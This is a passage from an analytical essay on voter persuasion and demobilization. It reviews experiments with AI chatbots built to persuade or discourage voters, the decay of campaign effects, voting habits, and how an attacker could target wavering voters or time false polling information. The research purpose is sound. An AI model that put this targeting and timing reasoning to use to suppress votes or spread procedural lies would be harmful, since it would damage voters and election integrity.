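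The AI was also much weaker than today's models. According to the published reviews, it was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues later compared several models in Canada and Poland and found no significant difference in persuasiveness, but those models came from the same generation.

The outcome was self-reported, and official voting records could not have replaced it. The researchers told participants about the chatbot's aims before election day to keep the experiment from affecting the real vote. Self-reports could hide a real effect, because many people don't like to admit that they might not vote. They could also exaggerate an effect, because a person who has just read several arguments against voting may lower their answer by a few points and vote anyway, as the research on negative campaigning suggests.

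Given these weaknesses, a modest effect is still possible. A large one is unlikely for this kind of conversation, because the experiment's confidence intervals exclude an average fall of more than 0.74 points from people's starting level. The experiment provides no evidence on the effect of false information about when or where to vote, and little on the effect of a stronger model that pursues only one aim.

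### Persuasion on its own

Once the chatbots stopped discouraging opponents, their effect on candidate preference more than tripled. Among 1,530 participants in Canada, people who talked to the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre ended up 10.0 points closer to him than people who talked to the one supporting Mark Carney. In Poland, the gap between the two sides was 9.9 points among people who talked to the standard version of the chatbot. The effect on vote choice was also large. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot.

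Mixed messages are only one possible reason for the smaller American effect. Lin and colleagues also suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a chatbot could add little. Their experiment on a less familiar question supports this explanation. In the week before the 2024 election, 501 people talked to chatbots about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among participants without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose chatbot argued against it.

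Unlike the presidential experiment, that experiment also had a neutral comparison group, whose members talked to a chatbot that tried to convince them that cats are better than dogs. Compared with this group, strong opponents of the measure moved 14.8 points towards it after talking to a chatbot that supported it, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away after talking to one that opposed it.

Much of the chatbots' effect seems to have come from their use of facts. When the researchers told the chatbots to argue without facts or evidence, the gap in candidate preference shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the person made no significant difference, which agrees with Simon and Altay's view that personalisation adds little.

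The largest study of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), tested opinions on policy rather than candidates, in more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises its results. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more, increasing its effect by up to half. A version that combined every technique shifted opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed, but it was also less accurate. The models that made the most factual claims were the most convincing but also made the most mistakes.

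These effects are much larger than the near-zero averages found in field experiments on campaign contact. But the chatbot experiments took place in controlled online settings, as Vargiu and Nai note. Outside those settings, voters can ignore a chatbot and also hear from the other side. Lin and colleagues similarly note that opponents responded most to persuasion but would have the least reason to start talking to the other side's chatbot.

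The experiments weaken the premise that persuasion is hard, which matters when comparing it with demobilization. People have settled loyalties, but an AI that held their attention for several minutes moved a noticeable share of them, at least in what they said immediately afterwards. The one test of using AI to discourage people from voting did not find that it made them less likely to vote.

### What remained a month later

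Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% replied. To estimate how much of the effect had lasted, they used each person's immediate change to predict the change that remained at the follow-up. In simplified form, the equation is

change at follow-up = a + b × immediate change + c × starting value

Here, b is the share of the change that lasted. The estimate was 0.34 for candidate preference. For voting likelihood, it was 0.39 among Harris supporters and 0.44 among Trump supporters. The estimates fell to about a quarter under the assumption that the effect had vanished in everyone who didn't reply.

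This method is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't compare the randomly assigned groups. Suppose a participant raises their stated likelihood of voting from 80 to 90 only because being asked again made them think harder, and still says 90 a month later. The method counts this as a lasting effect of the conversation. Lin and colleagues argue that such changes are unlikely within the few minutes between the first two measurements, but comparing the groups directly would avoid the problem.

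The researchers also report that direct comparison. The groups still differed by 26% of the original gap in candidate preference, and by 42% and 36% of the original gaps in voting likelihood, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a lasting effect, because in their simulations the direct comparison detected one only 41% of the time, compared with 85% for their main method.

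A third is therefore a reasonable but uncertain guess for how much of the effect lasted. For turnout, that would leave a gap of less than 1 percentage point between supporters whom one chatbot encouraged and supporters whom the other discouraged. One effect on vote choice was still significant at the follow-up. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. There was no matching difference in the share choosing Trump.

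### Agreeing and acting

Most studies of AI persuasion measure only attitudes, but voting is an action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether attitudes and actions go together in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes. For most of them, the AI urged them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or electoral reform. About a fifth discussed a neutral topic instead. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

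In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also led participants to give an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, in March 2026, which used newer models and different persuasive techniques, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points. These increases in signing are as large as those in many experiments with human canvassers, but the comparison is loose because the petitions and settings differ so much.

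The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found almost no correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing (r = 0.05). Across the eight techniques in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant, but with so few combinations, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate one; the 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5.

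Their results on factual information are more convincing because they compare randomly assigned groups. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but in the second experiment it was the worst of the eight techniques for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among the techniques raised it by 23.7. These differences are small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all.

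Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where chatbots changed the preferences of opponents and the voting likelihood of supporters.

Results from Poland give some further support to the idea that persuasion and mobilization work differently. Removing personalisation from the chatbot's messages did not significantly weaken its effect on candidate preference, but it seemed to eliminate the rise in voting likelihood among Trzaskowski's supporters. The pattern did not appear among Nawrocki's supporters, so it may be due to chance.

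Signing a petition is much easier than voting. Participants could sign within a minute or so of the conversation, on the same screen, while the researchers were paying them for their time. A voter has to remember the conversation on election day and may have to travel and queue. So we can't use the 19.7-point effect to estimate how many extra votes an AI could produce. But it does show that an AI can change people's behavior while hardly changing their opinions, so a small effect on opinions doesn't prove that a chatbot is harmless.

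### Chatbots that only inform

If facts change opinions more than actions, a chatbot that only informs voters should have little effect on turnout. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave 1,463 voters either California's official digital voter guide or an AI chatbot that drew its answers from that guide. Before the state's November 2024 election, each participant used the guide or chatbot to learn about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties.

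The chatbot helped people learn about the measure. Participants who had it answered detailed questions 18% more accurately than those with the guide, and were about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer. They also spent 80% longer looking up an aspect of the measure that they had said was important to them. A week later, however, the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz taken without either source. After the election, Ash and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how many people said they had voted.

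The result doesn't rule out a useful effect. If about three-quarters of the participants voted, the margin of error for the difference in turnout would be more than 4 percentage points either way, even if everyone had answered the final survey. Most campaign methods have effects too small for this experiment to detect. The comparison group had a voter guide to read, so the experiment measured the advantage of a chatbot over a document, not the effect of informing people who would otherwise have had nothing.

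The political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues tried a similar chatbot on nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, reports that the chatbot improved their knowledge of the parties' positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and 4 points on others. It had little effect on party preference or "voting intention", which could mean either whether people planned to vote or whom they planned to vote for. The chatbot was designed to be neutral and did not try to persuade anyone.

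These trials are mainly relevant to defending voters against AI-driven demobilization. An accurate chatbot may help voters check a suspicious claim about an election even if it doesn't raise turnout in general, but the trials didn't test that use. They also give some reason to doubt that ordinary AI answers about politics unintentionally lead many people to vote or stay home.

### From urging action to discouraging it

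Hackenburg and colleagues tested only attempts to get people to act, so we can't assume that AI would be equally good at stopping people from acting. The effects were strongest among people who already agreed with a petition but had not signed it. The AI gave them a reason to act on their existing views. Committed voters already act on theirs, so to keep them at home, a chatbot would have to convince them that not voting is consistent with supporting their candidate.

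Some of the techniques would also be hard to use to discourage voting. Encouraging people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values, or to imagine regretting that they did nothing, relies on the same social norm as the Michigan letters, and an AI arguing against voting could not appeal to that norm.

Inertia helps the demobilizer, however, because skipping an election takes no action, unlike signing a petition. A half-committed voter may need only a small excuse not to vote, and might accept one from a chatbot without changing any opinion. Measuring attitudes would not reveal this, because the person would still prefer the same candidate. So the experiments on AI persuasion can't rule out a danger from demobilization, no matter how many of them measure opinions.

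A direct test would randomly assign people to a neutral chatbot or to one designed only to discourage voting, and then look up whether they voted. In a real election, this would raise the same legal and ethical problems that stopped Barton's experiment on false information. Researchers could get closer to a direct test without those problems by studying smaller decisions, such as whether to sign a petition. They could ask people who plan to sign one to talk to an AI that argues it isn't worth the trouble, and count how many still sign.

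Until someone runs such a test, there is better evidence for using AI to mobilize supporters than to demobilize opponents. An attacker who brings one extra supporter to the polls gains as much as one who keeps an opponent at home. In the American experiment, conversations with supporters raised their likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, while conversations with opponents did not lower theirs. The increase among supporters is uncertain, since encouragement had no significant effect on supporters' likelihood of voting in Canada. Mobilization has the further advantage that a campaign could do it openly.

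## How long do the effects last?

In the American chatbot experiment, about a third of the change in candidate preference remained after a month. An effect matters to an election only if it lasts until people vote, so if a campaign contacts voters early, most of the effect may fade before the election. Some effects may also outlast the election, because voting or not voting in one election may make a person more likely to do the same in the next.

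### From the message to election day

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known measurement of how effects fade, from the 2006 Texas governor's race. Two months before the March primary, Rick Perry's campaign let researchers randomly choose when its advertisements would start in 18 media markets and how much television time it would buy in each. The television and radio advertising cost about $2 million, according to the paper. Interviewers polled voters in every market each day without mentioning the advertisements.

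J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television ads ran. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. The heaviest schedule cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded. But the ads persuaded those voters in January, and the effect had probably faded by the time people voted in March.

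Kalla and Broockman collected four experiments, including this one, in which researchers measured the effect of early contact twice. In three of them, the researchers also tested the same kind of contact close to election day. The table gives the effects on support for the candidate in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured at once |
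|---|---|---|---|
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Mail, state legislatures | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that early in a campaign voters have heard little, so a single message can influence them. By the last two months they have heard both sides, and most stick with their party. Early messages therefore persuade voters, but the effect fades, and messages sent too late for the effect to fade hardly persuade anyone.

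Most of these experiments are too small to show decay on their own. In Ohio, for example, the 95% interval for the later effect reaches 5.7 points, which would mean almost no decay. The precision-weighted average of the four is 4.1 points at first and −0.1 later (interval −2.2 to 1.9), so at least half the effect had probably gone. Some of the early estimates may have been high by chance, which would account for part of the drop. The table, for instance, includes Ohio's Senate race, where the canvassers had an early effect, but not its presidential race, where the same canvassers had none.

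The pattern also depends on party labels. In votes on ballot measures, where the ballot shows no party, campaign contact raised support by an average of 3.2 points. A canvass before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary had raised support for a candidate by about 11 points a week later. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

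### The advantage of a late message

The effect of a false election-day message about where to vote has to last only until the polls close. Officials start later than the sender, and in the same few hours they have to notice the message, write a correction and get it to the people who saw the lie. Like the sender, they have difficulty reaching voters. New Hampshire officials had more time because Kramer's calls went out two days before the primary. Defences that reach voters in advance, such as the postcards from Kentucky's county clerks, don't depend on a quick response.

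Persuaders can also wait until the last day, so decay need not put them at a disadvantage. But most voters in a general election have already heard their arguments, while a claim that a polling place moved that morning is new to everyone who hears it. The chatbots' effect on opinions about the Massachusetts ballot measure suggests that late persuasion may be more of a threat in primaries and referendums.

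Good timing helps deception more than it helps discouragement, because a discouraged voter can still reconsider before the polls close. Timing does seem to matter for appeals to vote, since Nickerson's unhurried phone calls raised turnout only when made in the final week.

An attacker who waits until just before the election can't reach people who have voted early or by post, and has no time to try several messages and repeat the one that works. Working America had to start its targeting experiments early to leave time to use the results. The effects it measured did not have to last, because the group only needed to learn whom to visit later.

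### Is voting a habit?

People who vote in one election are more likely to vote in the next, but that could be because the same people stay interested in politics. Voting is a habit, in the sense researchers use here, if the act itself makes a person more likely to vote again. To test this, they start with something random that got people to vote once, such as a letter, and look up the same people's records in later elections. The result is a carry-over ratio:

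carry-over ratio = effect on turnout in the later election ÷ effect on turnout in the first election

In an experiment before the 2010 midterm election, Connecticut's chief election official wrote to registered people who had never voted, assuring them that their ballots would be secret. *Ballot Secrecy Concerns and Voter Mobilization* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2014) compared them with people who got a similar letter that did not discuss secrecy. The assurance raised turnout by 3.8 percentage points in 2010 and by 1.5 points in the presidential election two years later. The ratio of the second effect to the first is 0.39.

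For every 100 people who voted in 2010 because of the letter, there were about 39 extra votes in 2012. This reading assumes that the letter affected 2012 turnout only by getting people to vote in 2010. That is doubtful, since someone who learned in 2010 that ballots are secret may still have known it in 2012. The ratio is also very uncertain, because the 1.5-point increase in 2012 is only about one standard error from zero. The true ratio could be anywhere from zero to about one. The evidence of a lasting effect is clearer in the August 2012 primary, where turnout was 1.1 points higher (a ratio of 0.29).

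The same paper covers a similar letter that a private group sent before Wisconsin's 2012 recall election. The letter raised turnout by 1.1 points in June and by about 0.4 in November, but the second figure is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 10,200.

Tracking voters in this way began with the New Haven experiment of 1998. In *Voting May Be Habit-Forming*, Gerber, Green and Shachar followed about 25,000 of the experiment's subjects into the local election of November 1999 and found that about 45% of the canvassers' effect remained. Follow-ups to six experiments with social-pressure mail found that between a third and a half of the effect remained after one to two years. But Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, mention a small Californian study that found no lasting effect, and a mailing that raised turnout in a primary but not in the general election after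 it.

Coppock and Green also tracked the people who received the Michigan letters of August 2006, which had raised turnout by up to 8 percentage points. The ratios were 0.14, 0.13 and 0.09 for the August primaries of 2008, 2010 and 2012, but only about 0.01 for the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012. Coppock and Green conclude that people get used to voting in a particular kind of election. Another reason for the low presidential ratios is that more than 90% of the people whom the letters had mobilized would have voted in November 2008 anyway, which left little room for an increase.

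Coppock and Green also used voter files from 17 states to compare Americans who turned 18 just before an election with those who turned 18 just after it. The two groups are almost the same age, but only the older one could vote in that election. Voting in 2008 raised the chance of voting in 2012 by about 12 percentage points, and such effects showed little sign of fading over as much as 20 years. *Measuring the Habit-forming Effects of Voting* (2015) puts the average effect at about 10 points. However, new voters may form habits more easily than older ones.

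Researchers disagree about which elections form habits. *Early voting experiences and habit formation* contrasts these results with Marc Meredith's earlier study of Californians, which found that being old enough to vote in a presidential election had a lasting effect, but being old enough to vote in the 2002 midterms did not.

Gerber and Green list two possible causes of carry-over other than habit. Campaigns may pay more attention to people who voted recently, and people may remember the original message. Neither seems to explain much. In Wisconsin, people who had received the social-pressure letter in June 2012 were 8.1 points more likely to get campaign mail that autumn, but hardly more likely to get a phone call and no more likely to get a visit. In Michigan, reminding some people in 2008 of an earlier letter did not raise their turnout.

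### Does a missed election carry over too?

All of these studies began by getting more people to vote. If voting builds a habit, missing an election should weaken it, but someone who has voted for 30 years may not lose the habit by missing once. Rain provides a more direct test because it keeps some people at home who would otherwise have voted.

Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl (2016), in *Habit Formation in Voting*, matched election-day rainfall to turnout in about 3,100 American counties for the presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. They compared each county with itself over time, after removing national changes from year to year and each county's own long-run trend. Each millimetre of rain lowered turnout by 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points.

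They then asked whether turnout was still lower four years later. Rain in one election cannot make it harder to get to the polls in the next, so a later drop suggests that the missed votes themselves had an effect. For each point of turnout lost in one election, turnout in the next was 0.6 to 1.0 points lower. As a check, they found that turnout in an election was unrelated to rain on the surrounding days or on the day of the next presidential election.

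A ratio of 1.0 would mean that the whole loss persisted four years later, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of about 0.12 for young voters. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from using county data. When rain keeps people at home, their friends and neighbours may also lose interest in voting, and county totals would include those lost votes. They estimate that such social effects could multiply the individual effect by as much as 1.7. If so, the ratio for individuals would be roughly 0.35 to 0.6. A covert campaign could set off the social effect if it concentrated on a single community, but might not if it reached scattered individuals.

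The result also depends on the statistical adjustments. Without the county trends, the relation between rain and same-day turnout disappears. Fujiwara and colleagues chose the adjustments by checking that rain on other days had no apparent effect. This is reasonable, but a finding that depends on such choices is less secure than one from a randomized experiment. They also found no immediate or later effect of rain in midterm elections with more than one candidate.

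A study from Mexico, cited by Coppock and Green, provides some further support. Atkinson and Fowler found that local religious festivals lowered turnout in the election held at the time and in the next one.

Rain and festivals involve no deception, though. A voter who discovers a deception may be more determined to vote next time, much as people on Florida's list of suspected non-citizens seem to have been. No study here followed voters after they were deceived into missing an election.

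The table shows how widely the ratios vary.

| What changed turnout | First election | Later election | Carry-over ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in New Haven | November 1998 | November 1999 | 0.45 | Gerber and colleagues |
| Letter on ballot secrecy | November 2010 | November 2012 | 0.39 | Gerber and colleagues |
| Michigan letters | August 2006 | August 2008 | 0.14 | Coppock and Green |
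| Michigan letters | August 2006 | November 2008 | 0.01 | Coppock and Green |
| Social-pressure letter in Illinois | April 2009 | April 2011 | 0.40 | Coppock and Green |
| Turning 18 in time to vote | November 2008 | November 2012 | 0.12 | Coppock and Green |
| Rain (county totals) | Presidential | Next presidential | 0.6 to 1.0 | Fujiwara and colleagues |

Suppose an attacker keeps 10,000 people at home who would otherwise have voted. The next election of the same kind would lose another 1,000 votes with a low ratio of 0.1, or 5,000 with a high ratio of 0.5. Later elections could add to either figure. Gerber and Green report that the Michigan letter listing a household's own voting record produced about 1,850 votes in August 2006 and another 900 over the next three August primaries. If missed votes carried over at the same rate, keeping the 10,000 people at home would lead to about 4,900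 more missed votes over three later elections.

Carry-over adds less to the appeal of demobilization than these totals suggest. Even with a carry-over ratio of 0.5, keeping one person at home takes 1.5 votes from the other side over two elections, while converting a voter changes the margin by two votes in the first election alone. The conversion may also last. Fujiwara and colleagues cite research by Mullainathan and Washington showing that people think better of a candidate after voting for them. A campaign that gets one more of its own supporters to the polls can expect similar carry-over, and the evidence for this is stronger because most of the carry-over studies measured mobilization.

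## Which voters can be pushed out of voting, and can an attacker find them?

Some registered voters almost never vote, and others almost never miss an election. A discouraging message can reduce the other side's vote only if it reaches someone who was going to vote and could still change their mind. The fifth premise of the argument for worrying about demobilization is that an attacker can find such people.

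### The threshold model

In the model where people vote when their net inclination u is above zero, u has a stable part and a random part. The stable part, x, is the person's propensity to vote in this election. The random part, ε, covers everything that nobody could predict, such as a sick child or a free afternoon. The person votes if x + ε > 0. If the random part follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, then

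chance of voting = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. The table shows what happens when a message raises or lowers x by 0.2, which is a large effect compared with those of most messages in field experiments.

| Chance of voting without a message | After a discouraging push | After an equal encouraging push |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% (−1.7 pp) | 11.9% (+1.9 pp) |
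| 30% | 26.0% (−4.0 pp) | 34.4% (+4.4 pp) |
| 50% | 45.0% (−5.0 pp) | 55.0% (+5.0 pp) |
| 80% | 76.6% (−3.4 pp) | 83.0% (+3.0 pp) |
| 95% | 94.0% (−1.0 pp) | 95.9% (+0.9 pp) |

A small push changes a person's chance of voting by roughly the size of the push times p(1 − p), where p is their chance of voting beforehand. The same push therefore has about five times as much effect on someone with a 50% chance of voting as on someone with a 95% chance.

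Two groups can therefore respond differently to a message even if it affects everyone's inclination equally. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (2024) explores this problem with simulated effects on attitudes to greenhouse gas regulation. When the outcome was a yes or no, a message that moved everyone's underlying attitude by the same amount still appeared to affect the parties differently. Similarly, if a suppression campaign lowers turnout more among young people than among pensioners, the reason may be that more young people were undecided about voting, not that they are more gullible.

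### Who responds to mobilization

A person's chance of voting also depends on the election. *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?* (Arceneaux and Nickerson, 2009) proposes that canvassers can mobilize only people who are close to indifferent about voting, and that general interest in the election determines who those people are. In a quiet local election they are the regular voters, because nobody else is considering voting. In a presidential election the regular voters have already decided to vote, so occasional voters are the ones close to indifferent. Data from 11 canvassing experiments fit this model.

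Malhotra, Michelson and colleagues (2011), in *Text Messages as Mobilization Tools*, found the same pattern in San Mateo County, California. They texted registered voters a reminder the day before a local election in November 2009 and a statewide primary in June 2010. The texts raised turnout by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points overall. In the local election, nearly all the increase came from habitual voters, while in the primary it came from casual ones.

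The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Malhotra and colleagues estimate that the text message raised habitual voters' turnout in the local election by about 16 points, twice the effect of the Michigan "neighbors" letter. Because the overall effect was below 1 point, habitual voters can have made up only about a twentieth of the 12,843 people in the sample, or some 600 people. An estimate from a group that small could easily be wrong by 8 points in either direction.

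A larger analysis seemed to show that regular voters generally respond more to mobilization. *Get Out the Vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) describes a study with Lynn Vavreck that combined 24 experiments on 1.2 million people. They estimated from each person's characteristics how likely that person was to vote without any contact. On average, mobilization had a larger effect on people who were already likelier to vote, which widened the turnout gap between them and everyone else. The "neighbors" letter raised turnout by about 2 percentage points among the least likely voters and nearly 12 among the most likely.

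The threshold model explains much of that range. Turnout in the Michigan primary was low, so the likelier voters had a chance of voting closer to 50% than to 100%. A uniform push strong enough to produce the letter's average effect would add about 9 points to a 50% chance of voting and 4 points to a 10% chance. The measured range is somewhat wider, and Enos and Fowler suggest this is partly because likely voters are easier to reach and more receptive once reached.

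*Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?* (Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 122 experiments. It sorted people into five bands by their predicted chance of voting, so that it could detect an effect that rose and then fell across the bands. In the United States, the effect was largest in the middle bands. Campaigns reached more people in each higher band, but among the people they reached, the effect was smallest for the likeliest voters. Experiments in other countries did not show this middle peak.

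Tomas-Valiente and colleagues also found the same pattern in high-turnout and low-turnout elections. This is compatible with Arceneaux and Nickerson's result because the five bands show each person's chance of voting in the particular election, which already reflects how much interest it attracted. A habitual voter might be in the middle band for a school board election and the top band for a presidential one.

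Other studies that divided people by voting record found mostly similar results. *An Experimental Test of Mobilization Effects in a Latino Community* (2012) reports a large increase in turnout among occasional voters and little among habitual voters or people who were registered but never voted. The Wisconsin letters also fit this pattern, since they worked better on people with a middling chance of voting than on the whole mailing list.

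### What this implies for demobilization

These experiments all tried to raise turnout, so any conclusion about demobilization is an inference. People who rarely vote would mostly stay home anyway, and habitual voters would probably vote despite a discouraging message. The people at risk are those in between, who in a national election are mostly occasional voters.

One experiment offers slight evidence that people with a medium propensity to vote can be moved in either direction. EGAP's *Effective Campaign Strategies*, a brief from a network of researchers who run field experiments, describes a canvassing drive in ordinary precincts and in precincts where people voted by mail. Among medium-propensity voters, canvassing raised turnout by 3.1% in the ordinary precincts and lowered it by 4.2% in the mail precincts. It had little effect on high-propensity voters in either type of precinct. Nobody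 intended the drop, and a surprising result in one subgroup may be due to chance. The AI experiment by Lin and colleagues is weak evidence against such an effect, because discouragement did not seem to work on the less certain voters.

An example shows how much an attacker could gain by finding the people who may or may not vote. Suppose that out of 1,000 registered voters, 200 have a 10% chance of voting, 200 have a 50% chance and 600 have a 95% chance. If everyone receives the discouraging push from the table, about 20 votes are lost, half of them from the 200 people with a 50% chance. If the attacker instead messages 1,000 people who all have a 50% chance, about 50 votes are lost. Knowing exactly how likely each person is to vote would therefore make each message about two and a half times as effective, but that would raise an effect of 0.2 points only to 0.5.

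A procedural lie, such as a false election date, stops anyone who believes it from voting. That lowers a habitual voter's chance of voting by 95 percentage points, and a rare voter's by 10. A believed lie therefore reduces turnout most among habitual voters, whom discouragement affects least. Habitual voters are probably harder to fool, because they know where and when they vote. But warnings about false polling information would miss many potential victims if officials sent them only to occasional voters.

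### Predicting who will vote and who will respond

American campaigns already try to predict how individual voters will behave. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes three kinds of score that campaigns calculate for each person in a voter database. Behavior scores estimate how likely the person is to take an action such as voting or donating. Support scores predict which candidate the person prefers. Responsiveness scores predict how the person will react if the campaign contacts them. Nickerson worked on experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and Rogers co-founded an institute that runs experiments for progressive groups.

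Turnout is the easiest of these to predict, because state records show who voted in past elections. Campaigns once used rules of thumb such as the "2 of 4 voter", someone who had voted in two of the last four general elections. Kling and Stratmann's consultants chose their robocall targets in much the same way. According to Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data*, past voting is still the best predictor of turnout, and party registration is the best predictor of vote choice. Data on what people buy or watch adds little to basic demographics. A few public facts already provide most of the useful information, which limits what AI could add by analysing the same files more cleverly.

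A good turnout score still might not identify marginal voters. Nickerson and Rogers warn that a support score of 50 means that half of the people with that score prefer the candidate, not that each person is undecided. Some may have strong views. Likewise, a group with an average turnout score of 50 could consist entirely of wavering people, or of committed voters and committed non-voters who look the same in the data. In the second case, a small push would change almost nothing. The peak in the middle bands of the American experiments suggests that some people with middle scores are wavering, but an attacker couldn't tell from the scores which ones.

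A campaign has to run an experiment to find out who responds. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) demonstrates this on data from the Michigan "neighbors" letter. The researchers first used the control group to predict whether each recipient would have voted without a letter, based on age, sex and voting record. They subtracted this prediction from what the recipient actually did. They then used a second model to find which characteristics went with large differences. They also did the reverse, predicting what people in the control group would have done if they had received a letter, and combined the results.

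The letter raised turnout most among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections, but seemed to lower it among a small number who had voted in only one. Even though the experiment included more than 229,000 people and the letter had an unusually large effect, the researchers advise checking such subgroup results on fresh data. A campaign whose messages changed turnout by only a fifth of a percentage point would need a far larger experiment to learn anything about who responds.

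Nickerson and Rogers say that it is generally difficult to predict who will respond to a particular message in a given election. Timing makes this harder still for demobilization. A persuader can survey people a few days after contacting them, as Working America did, and use the answers in the same campaign. Official records show who stayed home only after the election, so an attacker would have to apply the lessons to a later election or rely on what people say they will do.

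### The cost of misjudging partisanship

A discouraging message can lose the attacker votes if it reaches their own supporters, whereas a misdirected persuasive message is usually wasted. Nickerson and Rogers make a similar point about mobilization, which backfires when it brings out the opponent's supporters.

Suppose a share s of the people an attacker keeps at home support the other side, and the rest support the attacker's side. For every 100 people kept at home, the attacker gains a net 100 × (2s − 1) votes. Converting one opposing voter is worth two votes, so the attacker has to keep 2/(2s − 1) people at home to match it.

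| Share of those kept at home who support the other side | Net gain per 100 kept at home | Number kept at home to match one conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 votes | 2 |
| 90% | 80 votes | 2.5 |
| 75% | 50 votes | 4 |
| 60% | 20 votes | 10 |
| 50% | none | impossible |

Demobilization therefore has to be more than twice as easy as persuasion to help an attacker as much, unless the attacker has perfect information about partisanship. In the Canadian districts that Cornwall and Kessler studied, the opposition's average share was 60%, so false calls to randomly chosen voters would have lost four-fifths of their effect. The callers reportedly first asked people whom they supported. If so, that would explain how the organisers could have avoided most of this loss.

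The best targets for discouragement may also be the hardest to classify by party. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog discussing Nickerson and Rogers's article, notes that campaigns know more about regular voters than irregular ones, and more about their own supporters than other people. An attacker trying to discourage the other side's occasional voters therefore has the weakest data. But Nickerson and Rogers expect different organisations to produce similar scores and contact the same people, while nearly every campaign ignores people with low turnout scores. A discouraging message to someone whom no campaign has contacted would face less competition.

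An attacker can also reduce the penalty for reaching the wrong voters by choosing a message that only affects one side. Telling people that their candidate has betrayed them will not discourage the candidate's opponents. Acronym's advertisements may have worked this way, since they seemed to affect turnout in opposite directions among Biden and Trump leaners. False information about the election date, by contrast, can mislead supporters of either candidate.

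### Does tailoring by AI help?

Targeting can mean choosing whom to contact or adapting the message to each person. Language models can adapt messages at almost no cost, but doing so added little to persuasion in the Polish chatbot experiment.

Tailoring seemed to matter for turnout in that experiment, because removing it eliminated the rise in voting likelihood among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters. But the other two changes that Lin and colleagues tested also reduced the rise, by 3.6 points when the AI didn't use facts and by 6.0 points in a version they call non-specific. Since all three alternatives did worse than the standard version with these voters, the simplest explanation may be that the standard version's result was high by chance. Among Karol Nawrocki's supporters, the non-specific version did 5.8 points better than the standard one. No experiment appears to have tested whether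 tailoring makes an AI better at discouraging people from voting.

A conversation could also show an attacker whom to target. People who talk to a chatbot about an election may mention whom they support and whether they are sure to vote, which an attacker can only guess from a voter file. In the American experiment, encouragement had its largest effect on supporters who were less than certain to vote, and a chatbot could identify such people by asking. The attacker would then misjudge partisanship less often, but only among people willing to talk. A company that runs a popular chatbot would have this information about far more people than an outside attacker could persuade to talk.

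### Small averages and unequal harm

A suppression campaign can seriously damage one community while barely changing average turnout. In a state with 4 million registered voters, 200,000 of whom belong to a minority, a campaign that targets the minority and keeps 4,000 of its members home lowers turnout by 0.1 percentage points statewide and by 2 points within the minority. That might not change the result of the governor's race, but it could decide who represents the community on a city council.

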